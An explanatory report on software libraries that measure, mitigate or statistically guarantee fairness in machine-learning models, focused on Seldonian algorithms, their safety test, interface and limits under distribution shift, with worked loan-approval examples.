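# Software components that guarantee fairness, and whether they help or hinder developers and data scientists

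## Background: unfair models, fairness toolkits and what it means for one to help

Banks, employers and universities use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a place. Such a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, which a training program sets using records of past cases. A fairness toolkit is a software library that measures or limits differences in how a model treats groups of people. Its users are practitioners, meaning the developers, data scientists and machine-learning engineers who build models or the software around them.

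Most fairness toolkits compute fairness scores or are designed to improve them. A few return a trained model only if a statistical test shows, at a confidence level the practitioner picks, that the model will meet a stated fairness requirement on new data. Even if the mathematics behind this guarantee is right, the library can still make practitioners worse at their job, so finding out whether it helps requires studying the people who use it as well as the statistics.

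### How a model picks up a difference nobody programmed

Suppose a bank wants a model to sort loan applications. The bank has records of past applicants' income, debts, postcode and race, and of what the loan officer decided. The training program adjusts the model until its outputs match the officers' decisions as closely as possible. If the officers turned down too many people of one race, a model that matches their decisions well will do the same.

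Race is the protected attribute here, a characteristic that should not put anyone at a disadvantage. Deleting the race column often fails to make the model fair, because other columns carry some of the same information. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, give the example of zip codes that correlate with the residents' races.

A hypothetical example shows how much of the gap between two groups can remain after the race column is deleted. Suppose groups A and B are equally creditworthy, but loan officers approved 70% of A and 40% of B. The city has two districts with equal numbers of applicants. Group A makes up 90% of applicants in the north, and group B makes up 90% in the south. A model that uses only district will estimate an approval rate of 67% for the north and 43% for the south. If the bank approves people at those rates, about 65% of A and 45% of B get loans, so deleting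 the column has removed only about a third of the gap. If the bank instead approves everyone whose estimate is above 50%, everyone in the north gets a loan and no one in the south does. The bank then approves 90% of A and 10% of B, a gap of 80 percentage points compared with 30 under the officers.

*Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to Microsoft's open-source library Fairlearn, lists prejudiced decisions, features of the data (such as too few records about some group) and features of the system itself as causes of unfairness. Because these causes are hard to tell apart, the guide defines unfairness by the harm people suffer rather than by its cause.

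*AI Safety* introduces the work of the University of Massachusetts researchers who invented the best-known method for guaranteeing fairness. It describes how they trained three standard algorithms on data from 43,303 students to predict university grades from entrance exam scores. On a four-point scale, the average prediction error for men and women differed by about 0.3 points, to the women's disadvantage.

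### Three definitions of fairness

Someone has to decide what equal treatment means before a library can check a model for it. In another invented example, a bank has used a model to assess 100 applicants from each group, and it knows who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| Would not repay | 40 | 60 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 12 (30%) | 6 (10%) |
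| All approved, out of 100 | 60 (60%) | 38 (38%) |

In the formulas below, X stands for the details on the application, G for the applicant's group, h(X) for the model's decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay). The formulas restate those in Fairlearn's guide for a yes-or-no decision.

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group:

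P(h(X) = 1 | G = g) = P(h(X) = 1), for every group g.

The model fails, with 60% against 38%. Fairlearn reports the shortfall either as a difference (0.22) or as a ratio (0.63).

Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay, and requires that they have the same chance of approval whatever their group:

P(h(X) = 1 | G = g, Y = 1) = P(h(X) = 1 | Y = 1), for every group g.

Here the model passes, with 80% in both groups.

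Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would not repay:

P(h(X) = 1 | G = g, Y = y) = P(h(X) = 1 | Y = y), for every group g and for both y = 0 and y = 1.

The model fails again because it approves 30% of group A's bad risks and 10% of group B's. The same decisions are therefore fair by one definition and unfair by the other two, and in some situations no useful model can satisfy all three.

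Exact equality is unrealistic with real data, so practitioners write the requirement as an inequality, called a fairness constraint. Hoag and colleagues use the example of a constraint that lets the positive rates for men and women differ by at most 0.15. The model in the table would fail that limit but pass one of 0.25, and no theorem determines which limit to use.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds also depend on Y being reliable. A bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to, so it may use the officers' past decisions as the "true" outcome instead. A model that copied biased officers perfectly would then approve 100% of the people they approved and 0% of the rest, in every group, and so fully satisfy both definitions.

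### Measuring, mitigating and guaranteeing

Practitioners use all this through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that lets programmers use a library's functions without writing or reading the code behind them. In a typical example from the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, the practitioner bundles the data, the type of model and the constraints into one object, then runs the whole procedure with a single call. Each constraint is a short piece of text, such as `abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15`, where PR is the positive rate, M is male and F is female.

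A measuring component computes fairness scores for a dataset or a model without changing either. The metrics in AI Fairness 360, a library from IBM, are the standard example. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, count more than 71 of them and justify the number by arguing that no single metric suits every context. For the loan table, a measuring component would output 0.22, and the practitioner would decide what to do about it.

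A mitigating component is meant to reduce that 0.22, but it gives no statistical guarantee about new applicants. AI Fairness 360 launched with nine mitigation algorithms, and Fairlearn has several. Some change the data before training, for instance by giving certain records more weight. Others change how the model is trained, and others adjust the finished model's outputs, such as by using a separate cut-off score for each group.

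The missing assurance matters in practice. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran Fairlearn's main training method with three kinds of model at default settings. The equal-opportunity gap was zero on the training data but between 7.5% and 11.8% on test data. The models had in effect memorised the training records, so they made no errors there for the method to correct. Delaney and colleagues were promoting a rival toolkit and had picked models that memorise, so their figures show what can happen, not what usually happens. Their own library enforces fairness on data kept out of training, and its test gaps were 1.1% to 3.3%. It is still a mitigating component, though, because it returns the closest setting if none meets the constraint.

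A guaranteeing component returns no model in that situation. With the Seldonian Toolkit, the practitioner sets a constraint and a failure probability, δ, the highest acceptable chance that the toolkit returns a model that violates the constraint. The toolkit trains a model on part of the data, runs a safety test on the rest, and outputs either the model or "No Solution Found". Hoag and colleagues, who built it, cite two literature reviews that found no other family of methods with such high-confidence guarantees.

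The word "guaranteed" alone is a poor guide to what a toolkit provides. PyPI's *fairness_training* page advertises guaranteed constraints for neural networks, meaning that the software forces each batch of predictions to satisfy them. This guarantee applies to the batch and has no δ for people outside it.

Surveys of the field seldom distinguish tools that guarantee fairness from tools that only mitigate bias. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) sorts 62 open-source tools into 30 that only detect bias and 32 that also mitigate it. It lists a Seldonian technique among methods that alter data before training, but the Seldonian algorithm does not do this. Most research on how practitioners behave also concerns libraries that measure and mitigate bias, and its results may not apply to a library that can withhold a model.

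### From 2017 to 2026

Public interest rose after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Bellamy and colleagues describe the libraries that followed. Fairness Measures, FairTest and Themis, all from 2017, detected bias but did not reduce it. Themis-ML and Fairness Comparison, both from 2018, combined metrics with a few algorithms for reducing bias.

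The two libraries that still dominate, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, both appeared in 2018. On piwheels, a site that tracks releases of Python packages, the *fairlearn* page dates Fairlearn's earliest listed version to 21 June, and the *aif360* page dates AI Fairness 360's to 14 September.

Guarantees came a little later, when a 2019 report in *Science* introduced Seldonian algorithms, according to the Seldonian Toolkit's own website, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*. Usable software took three more years. The toolkit's testing library was first released in July 2022, according to piwheels' *seldonian-experiments* page, and Hoag and colleagues published their description of the whole toolkit in 2023.

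*What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% of fairness projects went inactive within three years, and that 32.2% were active on data running to 2024. The survey of 62 tools also found 32% active, but this is not independent confirmation because the two papers share a lead author and largely the same list of projects.

Fairlearn is still maintained. Version 0.14.0 came out on 7 June 2026, and its *v0.14.0* change list is mostly upkeep, such as support for a newer version of Python. AI Fairness 360 counted as active in the 2024 data, but in October 2026 the latest release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was still 0.6.1, from 8 April 2024.

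The Seldonian Toolkit's status is less clear. Its testing library reached version 0.2.5 in January 2024, and its core library had reached 0.8.10 by June of that year, according to PyPI's *Core library for Seldonian algorithms* page. In June 2026 the toolkit's *Coming soon* page still listed features planned for spring 2023. An outdated web page is weak evidence about the code, but a bank deciding whether to build on the toolkit would want to ask whether the code is still maintained.

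### What would count as help

The most direct way to judge whether a toolkit helps is to measure how fair and accurate the resulting model is on data not used in training. The next measure is the time and effort the toolkit takes to use. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's website, a data scientist can be "up and running in minutes", which may be true of the call that starts the procedure. The toolkit's *Tutorial D*, a worked loan example with records of 1,000 people from Germany, shows more of the work involved. It first converts the file, derives a male or female label from a column that mixed sex with marital status, expands the categories into 59 columns and describes those columns in a second file. A practitioner who then gets "No Solution Found" has to work out whether the cause is the training settings, too little data or too strict a constraint.

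A practitioner can obtain a fair model without being able to explain in what sense it is fair, or without considering the full range of harms it could cause. Fairlearn's guide lists four kinds of harm: withholding opportunities such as loans, working less well for some people, repeating stereotypes, and treating a group as if it did not exist. The library mostly suits the first two, "since these are easiest to measure". A practitioner who considers only the harms the library has metrics for could miss the other two.

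Practitioners can trust a model or tool too little, for instance by ignoring a sound warning, or too much. Over-trust means relying on it more than the evidence justifies, such as by reading a passed test for one constraint as proof that a model is fair in general. The last measure of whether a toolkit helps is adoption, because even a library with good proofs does nothing for practitioners who never install it.

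A component could easily do well on some of these and badly on others. The strongest case for guarantees concerns the model itself. The University of Massachusetts researchers argue that people who apply machine learning are often not experts in it and cannot reasonably be expected to find and fix the cause of unfair behaviour. Their framework therefore shifts that task to the algorithm's designer. On the student data, their algorithms kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with 95% confidence, without requiring the user to diagnose anything.

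A toolkit that takes over the work of making a model fair may also lead practitioners to think less about fairness. Fairlearn's guide warns of a "ripple effect trap", in which a new technology changes the behaviour of the people around it. Its example is a bank whose loan officers talk less with clients and colleagues once they have a model's score, because they assume the score is good enough. The guide offers this as an illustration, without data, and the officers are users of a finished model, not practitioners. But a practitioner whose library has just certified a model could plausibly be tempted to rely on the result in the same way, and one such library's documentation tells readers, "You should not need to interact with the safety test API directly."

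The German loan tutorial shows a choice that an API cannot make for the practitioner. Its constraint requires the positive rates of men and women to be within a ratio of 0.9, where "positive" means a prediction of high credit risk, which makes a loan less likely. Suppose a bank refuses everyone the model labels high-risk, and so approves 95% of men and 90% of women. The ratio of approval rates is 0.95, which would pass, but the ratio of refusal rates is 5% to 10%, or 0.5, which fails. The engine will enforce whichever ratio it receives, so the practitioner still has to notice which one they wrote.

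## What the guarantee says: the theory

A bank that trains a model on 1,000 past applicants may happen to have a sample in which an unfair model looks fair. No training method can rule this out with a finite set of records, but Seldonian algorithms limit how often it happens. They are named after Hari Seldon, an Isaac Asimov character who predicted the future in probabilities. The name contrasts them with Asimov's laws of robotics, which were meant to forbid harm outright.

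### The definition

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, write the guarantee as an inequality:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

From the inside out, the symbols are:

- D is all the data the practitioner supplies. It counts as random because another sample of applicants from the same population would have produced different records.
- a is the whole procedure that turns data into an output, including the training and the final test.
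- a(D) is that output, which is either a model or "No Solution Found".
- g scores a model's unfairness on a scale where zero is the limit and anything above zero is a violation.
- δ is the failure probability that the practitioner chose.

Suppose a bank wants the approval rates of men and women to differ by at most 0.15. For a model θ,

g(θ) = |P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman)| − 0.15.

These are the true rates in the population of all possible applicants, and nobody can observe them directly. A model with a true gap of 0.10 has g = −0.05 and meets the constraint, while one with a true gap of 0.20 has g = 0.05 and violates it.

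If the bank could repeatedly collect a fresh dataset and run the procedure on it, at most a fraction δ of the runs would return a model that violates the constraint. Thomas and colleagues say that what is random here is "a common point of confusion". The data are random, and so is the model chosen from them, but any particular model either violates the constraint or doesn't.

That is why the guarantee can't be defined more simply as "this model must be fair with probability 95%". Any given model is either fair or unfair, so the probability that it is fair is 1 or 0, and nobody knows which.

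Thomas and colleagues also reject letting the program pick any model that the data show to be fair with 95% confidence, because training compares an enormous number of models. Suppose there are 100 models, all unfair, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking fair on a given dataset. At least one would look fair 99.4% of the time, and a program that searches for fair-looking models would find it. In general, the chance of ending up with an unfair model can be as high as δ times the number of models.

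### From data to output

The practitioner supplies the data, a type of model, one or more constraints, and a δ for each constraint. The model must be defined by a fixed set of numbers, such as a logistic regression or a neural network. The Seldonian Toolkit does not support random forests, for example.

The algorithm first splits the records into candidate data and safety data. The linear-regression version that Thomas and colleagues published puts 20% of the records in the candidate data and 80% in the safety data, while the toolkit's German loan tutorial uses 40% and 60%. A larger safety set makes the final test easier to pass but leaves fewer records for training.

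Candidate selection then uses the candidate data to train a single model, the most accurate one it can find that also seems likely to pass the safety test. To estimate whether a model will pass, the program uses the candidate data to forecast the result of a test on as many records as the safety data contain. One version of the regression algorithm doubles the margin of error in this forecast, because an optimistic forecast would lead it to choose models that then fail. In the Seldonian Toolkit, candidate selection produces a model even when it is unlikely to pass.

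The safety test then applies the candidate model to the safety data and computes an upper bound on g, which the model's true g exceeds with probability at most δ. If the bound is zero or below, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

In the strict version of the algorithm, the bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages. Take n independent values that all lie within a range of width b. With probability at least 1 − δ, their true mean is no higher than

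sample average + b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The theorem holds for any distribution of the values. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Making δ much smaller widens the margin only moderately, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

### Why the safety test is enough

The proof starts with fixed candidate data, so candidate selection has produced one particular model. If that model meets the constraint, no violation is possible, because the algorithm returns either that model or no model.

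If the model violates the constraint, its true g is above zero. The algorithm returns it only when the upper bound is zero or below, and therefore below the true g. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the bound is too low to δ. This limit holds for any model that candidate selection produces, so it also holds on average over all the candidate data the bank might have drawn.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the training. A badly written or even malicious candidate selection step could make "No Solution Found" more common, but it could not raise the rate of unfair models above δ. However, candidate selection must not use the safety data. If it did, the model could look fair only because of chance patterns in that data, which the test is meant to catch, and the problem of the 100 models would return. The safety records also have to be independent draws from the population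 on which the bank will use the model, so distribution shift can break the guarantee.

The proof counts "No Solution Found" (NSF) as meeting the constraint, which Thomas and colleagues make explicit by requiring g(NSF) ≤ 0. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, has the opposite sign. Read literally, that would make every refusal a violation.

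So a refusal is fair by definition, but the bank still has to decide who gets a loan. If it goes back to its biased loan officers, the guarantee has held but the applicants are no better off. Thomas and colleagues say that the framework suits cases where there is already some way of deciding, and concede that it may not be viable where the algorithm has to produce a decision. They also point out that a program that always outputs "No Solution Found" satisfies the definition. To judge whether an algorithm is useful, one therefore also has to know how often it returns a model and how accurate that model is.

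### The approval example in numbers

Suppose the safety data contains n men and n women, and the candidate model approves 50% of the men and 45% of the women. The observed gap is 0.05, the limit is 0.15 and δ is 0.05.

Each of the two observed rates could be too high or too low, which makes four possible errors, so the calculation allots a quarter of δ to each. By Hoeffding's inequality, each observed rate then lies within √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) of the true rate. In the worst case both errors hide part of the gap, so the upper bound on the true gap is

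0.05 + 2√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

| People per group | δ | Margin | Upper bound on the gap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.094 | 0.144 | Model |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.182 | No Solution Found |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.179 | No Solution Found |

The observed gap is the same in every row, but in the second and third rows there was too little data to rule out a gap above 0.15 at the confidence the bank asked for. "No Solution Found" therefore doesn't mean that the model is unfair.

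With δ = 0.05, this model needs at least 877 people per group to pass. Making δ fifty times stricter, at 0.001, raises that to 1,659, which is less than double. The observed gap matters more. If the gap were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the bank would need 3,506 people per group with δ still at 0.05.

The model also has to meet a stricter limit in the sample than the one the practitioner writes. With 1,000 people per group and δ = 0.05, a model passes a constraint of 0.15 only if its observed gap is 0.056 or less. A practitioner who chose 0.15 as the largest tolerable gap will usually get a model with a gap well below that, and the model may be less accurate as a result.

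The pseudocode in the report by Thomas and colleagues calculates the bound another way. It forms pairs with one person from each group, takes the difference within each pair, and splits δ in two instead of four. For the three rows above, this gives slightly tighter bounds of 0.136, 0.171 and 0.173, and the outputs don't change.

Replacing Hoeffding's inequality gives a bigger reduction in the data needed. The inequality holds for any distribution, so it has to allow for the worst one, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that strictly Seldonian algorithms can need an impractical amount of data. Their alternative, a quasi-Seldonian algorithm, uses an approximate bound such as Student's t-test. The t-test estimates how much the data vary instead of assuming the worst, but it treats the sample average as normally distributed, which is only roughly true.

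In the example with 500 people per group, a t-test on pairs gives an upper bound of about 0.112. The model that failed with Hoeffding's inequality would pass with the t-test, and about 200 people per group would be enough for it to pass. But the guarantee that the failure probability is at most δ would hold only approximately.

Most practitioners will meet the approximate version first. The Seldonian Toolkit's loan tutorial uses the t-test, with a note that the algorithm is technically quasi-Seldonian. The University of Massachusetts result on student grades also came from t-test versions, so Thomas and colleagues give its confidence as "approximately 95%". The approximation is usually good for a large sample of yes-or-no decisions. It is riskier for small groups, or for quantities with rare extreme values, such as financial losses.

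### Two likely misreadings

"95% confidence that the model is fair" refers to a constraint that compares approval rates across two groups. A model can meet this constraint while turning down a particular woman who would have repaid her loan. The guarantee therefore does not mean that each applicant has a 95% chance of fair treatment, though a practitioner could read it that way.

The guarantee doesn't cover each month's figures either. Suppose a model's true approval rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, a gap well within the limit. In a month with 100 male and 100 female applicants, the observed gap will exceed 0.15 about one time in five by chance. Anyone who monitors the model monthly should expect such months, which don't show that the safety test failed.

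The confusion is more likely when the constraint itself contains a probability. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier that must miss a malignant tumour at most 0.1% of the time. The 0.1% applies across patients, while δ applies across datasets, so tightening δ makes the hospital less likely to end up with a model that misses too many tumours but doesn't change the permitted 0.1%.

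With δ = 0.05, the procedure returns an unfair model in at most 5% of all runs, including the runs that return nothing. The share of unfair models among those it returns can therefore be higher than 5%.

Suppose 1,000 banks each run the procedure once on their own data. If every candidate model is unfair, up to 50 of the banks may get a model, and all 50 of those models are unfair. The procedure has stayed within its limit, because the other 950 banks got "No Solution Found". The share of unfair models among those returned depends on how many candidates were fair to begin with and how many of the fair ones passed:

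| Unfair candidates | Fair candidates | Unfair models returned, at most | Fair models returned | Unfair share of returned models, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 50 (one in ten passes) | 33% |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 400 (eight in ten pass) | 6% |
| 100 | 900 | 5 | 720 (eight in ten pass) | 0.7% |

Medical screening has the same problem. If a disease is rare, a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The worry here is a bank that has little data and uses a type of model that tends to produce large gaps, because few candidates will be fair and few of those will pass.

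These figures are upper limits. When the test uses Hoeffding's inequality, unfair models usually pass far less often. With 1,000 people per group and approval rates near one half, a model with a true gap of 0.151 would pass about once in 100,000 attempts, compared with the limit of 5 in 100. The t-test version comes much closer to the limits. In both versions, the limits assume that each bank runs the procedure once, rather than repeating it until a model passes.

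The toolkit's plots follow the definition. When the loan tutorial calculates the Seldonian algorithm's failure rate, it counts "No Solution Found" as safe. The failure rate can therefore be below 5% even if every returned model is unfair, so a practitioner should read it alongside the plot of how often the algorithm returned a model.

### The interface

In code, most of this fits into a few lines. This is the approval example, in the form that the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C* uses for a simpler problem:

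```python
constraint_strs = ['abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15']
deltas = [0.05]
# spec is an object that holds the data, model, constraints and deltas
SA = SeldonianAlgorithm(spec)
passed_safety, solution = SA.run()
```

If the model passes the safety test, `passed_safety` is `True` and `solution` contains the model's parameters. If it fails, `passed_safety` is `False` and `solution` is the string `"NSF"`.

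The constraint string is written in a small language that has the four arithmetic operations, the functions `min`, `max`, `abs` and `exp`, constants, and names for standard statistics such as `PR` (positive rate), `FPR` (false positive rate) and `TPR` (true positive rate). A vertical bar restricts a statistic to a group, which can be defined by more than one attribute. For example, `(FPR | [F,R1]) <= 0.2` limits the false positive rate for women of one race to at most 0.2. Practitioners can also add their own statistics.

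The inequality sign is optional, and the engine reads a string without one as "less than or equal to zero". This is convenient but easy to get wrong. The string `0.8 - min(...)`, where the brackets contain the two ratios of positive rates, requires the smaller ratio to be at least 0.8. A practitioner who writes `min(...) - 0.8` instead requires it to be at most 0.8, so the model must treat the groups differently. Both strings are valid, so the engine would enforce the reversed requirement with high confidence.

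For people who don't want to type constraints, the toolkit has a graphical builder that runs in a web browser. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation*, the user uploads a CSV file, fills in details about the data, builds the constraints, enters a δ for each and presses "Submit". The builder then saves a file that the engine can load. It has five ready-made fairness constraints, and users can assemble others by dragging blocks together. In the loan tutorial, the user clicks "Disparate impact", replaces the 0.8 block with a 0.9 block, and types 0.05 for δ.

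Hoag and colleagues wanted the toolkit to connect domain experts with software engineers. Doctors or hiring managers know what would count as unfair in their field but don't build the software, and the engineers who do are typically not experts in that field or in machine learning. The toolkit's builder lets the domain experts write the requirement. But they must also choose δ, which sets how often the statistical procedure is allowed to fail, and few hiring managers will have a view on that.

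Hoag and colleagues call δ the "confidence level", as do the builder's documentation and a comment in Tutorial C's code, but in statistics that term usually means 1 − δ, a number like 95%. A practitioner who therefore enters 0.95 has accepted a 95% chance of getting an unfair model. In the approval example with 500 people per group, δ = 0.95 would lower the upper bound from 0.182 to 0.126, and the model that failed would pass.

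Tutorial C also fits a line to 1,000 artificial data points under two constraints, which require the average squared error to be at most 2.0 and at least 1.25, each with δ = 0.1. The lower limit is contrived, but it imitates a fairness constraint that conflicts with accuracy. The engine returns a line with an error of about 1.61 on the safety data. A separate command prints the upper bounds on the two constraints, about −0.24 and −0.27. Both are below zero, so the line passed. `SA.run()` doesn't return these bounds itself, though they would be useful to practitioners because they show how narrowly a model passed.

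Each δ applies only to its own constraint. If two constraints each have a δ of 0.1, the procedure can have up to a 0.2 chance of returning a model that violates at least one of them. A practitioner who wants 90% confidence in both together could set each δ to 0.05, or combine the two requirements into a single constraint.

### Other kinds of assurance

A bank that already has a model may only want to check it. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, describe a tool for this called VeriFair. It treats the model as a black box, feeds it simulated people, and reports whether it meets a fairness requirement. The guarantee is

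Pr(Ŷ = Y) ≥ 1 − Δ,

where Ŷ is the tool's answer, Y is the correct answer and Δ is the chance of error that the user will accept.

In their example, a program offers a job to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years' experience. The simulated men have 15 years' experience on average and the women 10, with the same spread, and college rankings don't depend on sex. The women's offer rate must be at least 80% of the men's. The rates are about 84% for women and 98% for men, a ratio of 0.86, so the program meets the requirement.

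VeriFair samples until it has enough evidence to decide. The usual form of Hoeffding's inequality requires a sample size fixed in advance, so the tool uses a variant that stays valid however long the sampling continues. VeriFair may never stop if the ratio exactly equals the limit.

Bastani and colleagues ran VeriFair on a neural network with about 16 million parameters and Δ set to one in ten billion, and it finished in 697 seconds. This Δ isn't comparable with the Seldonian safety test's δ of 0.05, because the two methods use different data. VeriFair can generate any number of simulated people from a program that the user must supply to describe the population. The one-in-ten-billion figure holds for that simulated population, so if the program describes real applicants badly, the answer may be wrong about them. The Seldonian test needs no such program, but it uses records of real people,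 which are scarce.

On the other hand, VeriFair can report with confidence that a model is unfair, which a result of "No Solution Found" never establishes. The two approaches also overlap, because a bank with a finished model and a fresh set of real records could skip candidate selection and run only the safety test, which would be a form of verification.

Fairlearn's main training method, known as reductions, comes with a different kind of guarantee called a generalization bound, a theorem that limits how much a model's unfairness in the population can exceed its unfairness in the training data. Because training uses the data to choose the model, the bound has to hold for every model that training could have produced. This makes it looser than the limit a test on held-out records would give.

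In the approval example, suppose the bank tested the model on the same 1,000 people per group that it had used to choose among a million models. The simplest correction would divide δ by a million, which would raise the upper bound from 0.144 to 0.241. More refined bounds replace the number of models with a measure of how flexible the model type is, but the bounds for very flexible types are still weak. A theorem of this kind is therefore consistent with Delaney and colleagues' Fairlearn result, where the gap vanished on the training data but not on the test data.

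According to Thomas and colleagues, Fairlearn's bounds limit how severe the unfairness is likely to be, but the method doesn't use them to control how often it returns a model that is too unfair. The distinction is real, although Thomas and colleagues were promoting a competing method. They add that someone could build a Seldonian algorithm out of Fairlearn by rejecting any model whose bound is too high. Reductions can also train on all the data instead of setting most of it aside for a test, an advantage they say little about.

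*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the most recent of these alternatives, conformal control, to systems that take actions, such as a language model that answers medical questions. The user starts with an old policy known to be safe and a new one that performs better but is untested. The method uses data from the old policy to calculate how far the system can move towards the new one. If the evidence is weak, the system stays close to the old policy. A practitioner therefore gets a usable policy where a Seldonian algorithm might return nothing, provided that a safe policy already exists.

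Conformal control keeps the expected loss at or below a level α that the user picks, where the loss might be 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one. The expectation averages over the calibration data as well as new cases, so there is no separate δ. Suppose α is 0.05, and half of the possible calibration datasets lead to a system that is never wrong while the other half lead to one that is wrong 10% of the time. The average loss is 0.05, so the conformal guarantee holds. This would violate a Seldonian constraint of "wrong at most 5% of the time, with δ = 0.05", because half of the runs exceed the 5% limit.

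A Seldonian algorithm could return a system that is wrong 5% of the time in 19 runs out of 20 and wrong every time in the remaining run. It would still satisfy its guarantee, but its average error would be almost 10%, about double what conformal control allows. Which guarantee is better depends on whether the user cares more about the average error or the chance of ending up with a bad system.

The guarantee is also hard to apply to fairness because Prinster and colleagues define the loss for one case at a time, whereas a gap in approval rates exists only between groups. Their experiments cover medical answers, active learning and the design of biological molecules, and none tests a fairness constraint.

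## Where the guarantee stops: limits shown by theory

The Seldonian guarantee covers only the written constraint, and it holds only if the bank runs the procedure once, on independent records from the population it will serve. A bank can break one of these conditions without noticing, for instance by expanding into a new region or rerunning the procedure until a model passes. Researchers have found workarounds for several of these problems, but most workarounds need more data or a new assumption.

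### Applicants who differ from the records

Distribution shift is a difference between the population the data came from and the population the model is used on. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter on auditing real decisions, describes the assumption that the two match as "almost never true in practice".

Shift can make a model unfair even if nobody touches the model. Suppose a bank's constraint limits the gap between men's and women's approval rates to 15 percentage points, and its model approves people at these rates:

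| Applicants | Men approved | Women approved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| South | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| All, if 80% are northern | 58% | 52.4% | 5.6 |
| All, if 80% are southern | 52% | 35.6% | 16.4 |

The bank trains and tests the model when 80% of its applicants are northern. It then opens branches in the south until 80% are southern. The gap nearly triples and exceeds the limit, although the model still treats each region as before.

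Black, Gillis and Hall (*D-Hacking*, 2024) measured the effect with Fairlearn, which mitigates unfairness without any guarantee. They trained four types of model to equalise selection rates for men and women, using mortgage records from one area of Boston, then tested the models on another area. For logistic regression, the gap in selection rates rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. The gap also rose for the other three types, and for all four in a similar test on census income data.

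*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier et al., 2022) extends the Seldonian guarantee to one kind of distribution shift. In a demographic shift, groups' shares of the population change, but the mix of people within each group stays the same. Its algorithms, called Shifty, need no data from the new population if the practitioner can state the new shares.

The safety test then reweights the old records. Each record from group t gets the weight

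φ(t) = (group t's share after the shift) / (group t's share in the records),

with the shares taken among the people a statistic covers, such as women. In the example, each southern record counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times and each northern record 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. If the safety data contain 800 northern and 200 southern women, the estimated approval rate is

(800 × 0.25 × 0.58 + 200 × 4 × 0.30) / 1,000 = 35.6%,

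which is the right figure for the new population. Candidate selection uses the same weights, so it favours models with a smaller gap in the south.

This requires more data, because the estimate now depends mostly on 200 women instead of 1,000. The weighted values range from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, so the margin from Hoeffding's inequality becomes four times as wide. Returning it to its original width takes 16 times as many records. With the t-test, which Giguere and colleagues used, the example needs between four and five times as many records as it would with a fresh sample from the new population.

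A bank seldom knows each group's future share of applicants exactly, so Shifty also accepts a range for each share. It searches those ranges for the mix with the highest upper bound on unfairness, and uses that bound in the safety test. If the bank expects between 20% and 60% of applicants to be southern, the largest true gap is 12.8 points. The gap would exceed the limit only if the southern share passed 72%.

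The guarantee fails if the range is wrong or if the people within a group change. For instance, if a recession cuts southern women's incomes, the old southern records no longer describe them, however those records are weighted. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) covers more kinds of shift. It proves a limit on how much unfairness can grow when the population changes by no more than a known amount, whatever the cause, but someone still has to supply that amount.

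Giguere and colleagues simulated shifts in census data and in the student records that Thomas and colleagues had used. Shifty kept its failure rate within the 5% limit, while algorithms that ignored the shift often exceeded it. In one test, a racial group went from 0.6% of the students to 30%, so each of its records counted about 50 times. Shifty then tended to return "No Solution Found" for three of the five fairness definitions. Giguere and colleagues attributed this to strict constraints, though the heavy weights probably contributed.

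Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. In *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues confirmed that the fairness guarantee held but could not confirm the original finding that it did not reduce accuracy. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023) published another attempt, *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*. The "¬" is the journal's mark for a replication that did not succeed.

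### Harm that arrives later

A constraint on approval rates applies when the lender makes a decision, but a loan can leave a borrower worse off two years later. This later effect is called delayed impact.

Suppose a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100. A bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. Group B's 30 borrowers each have an 80% chance of repaying, so their scores rise by an expected total of 30 × (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100) = 600 points. To meet demographic parity, the bank approves another 30 people from group B, who each have a 40% chance of repaying. Their expected total change is 30 × (0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100) = −1,200 points. The two groups now have equal approval rates, but group B can expect to lose 600 points in total instead of gaining 600.

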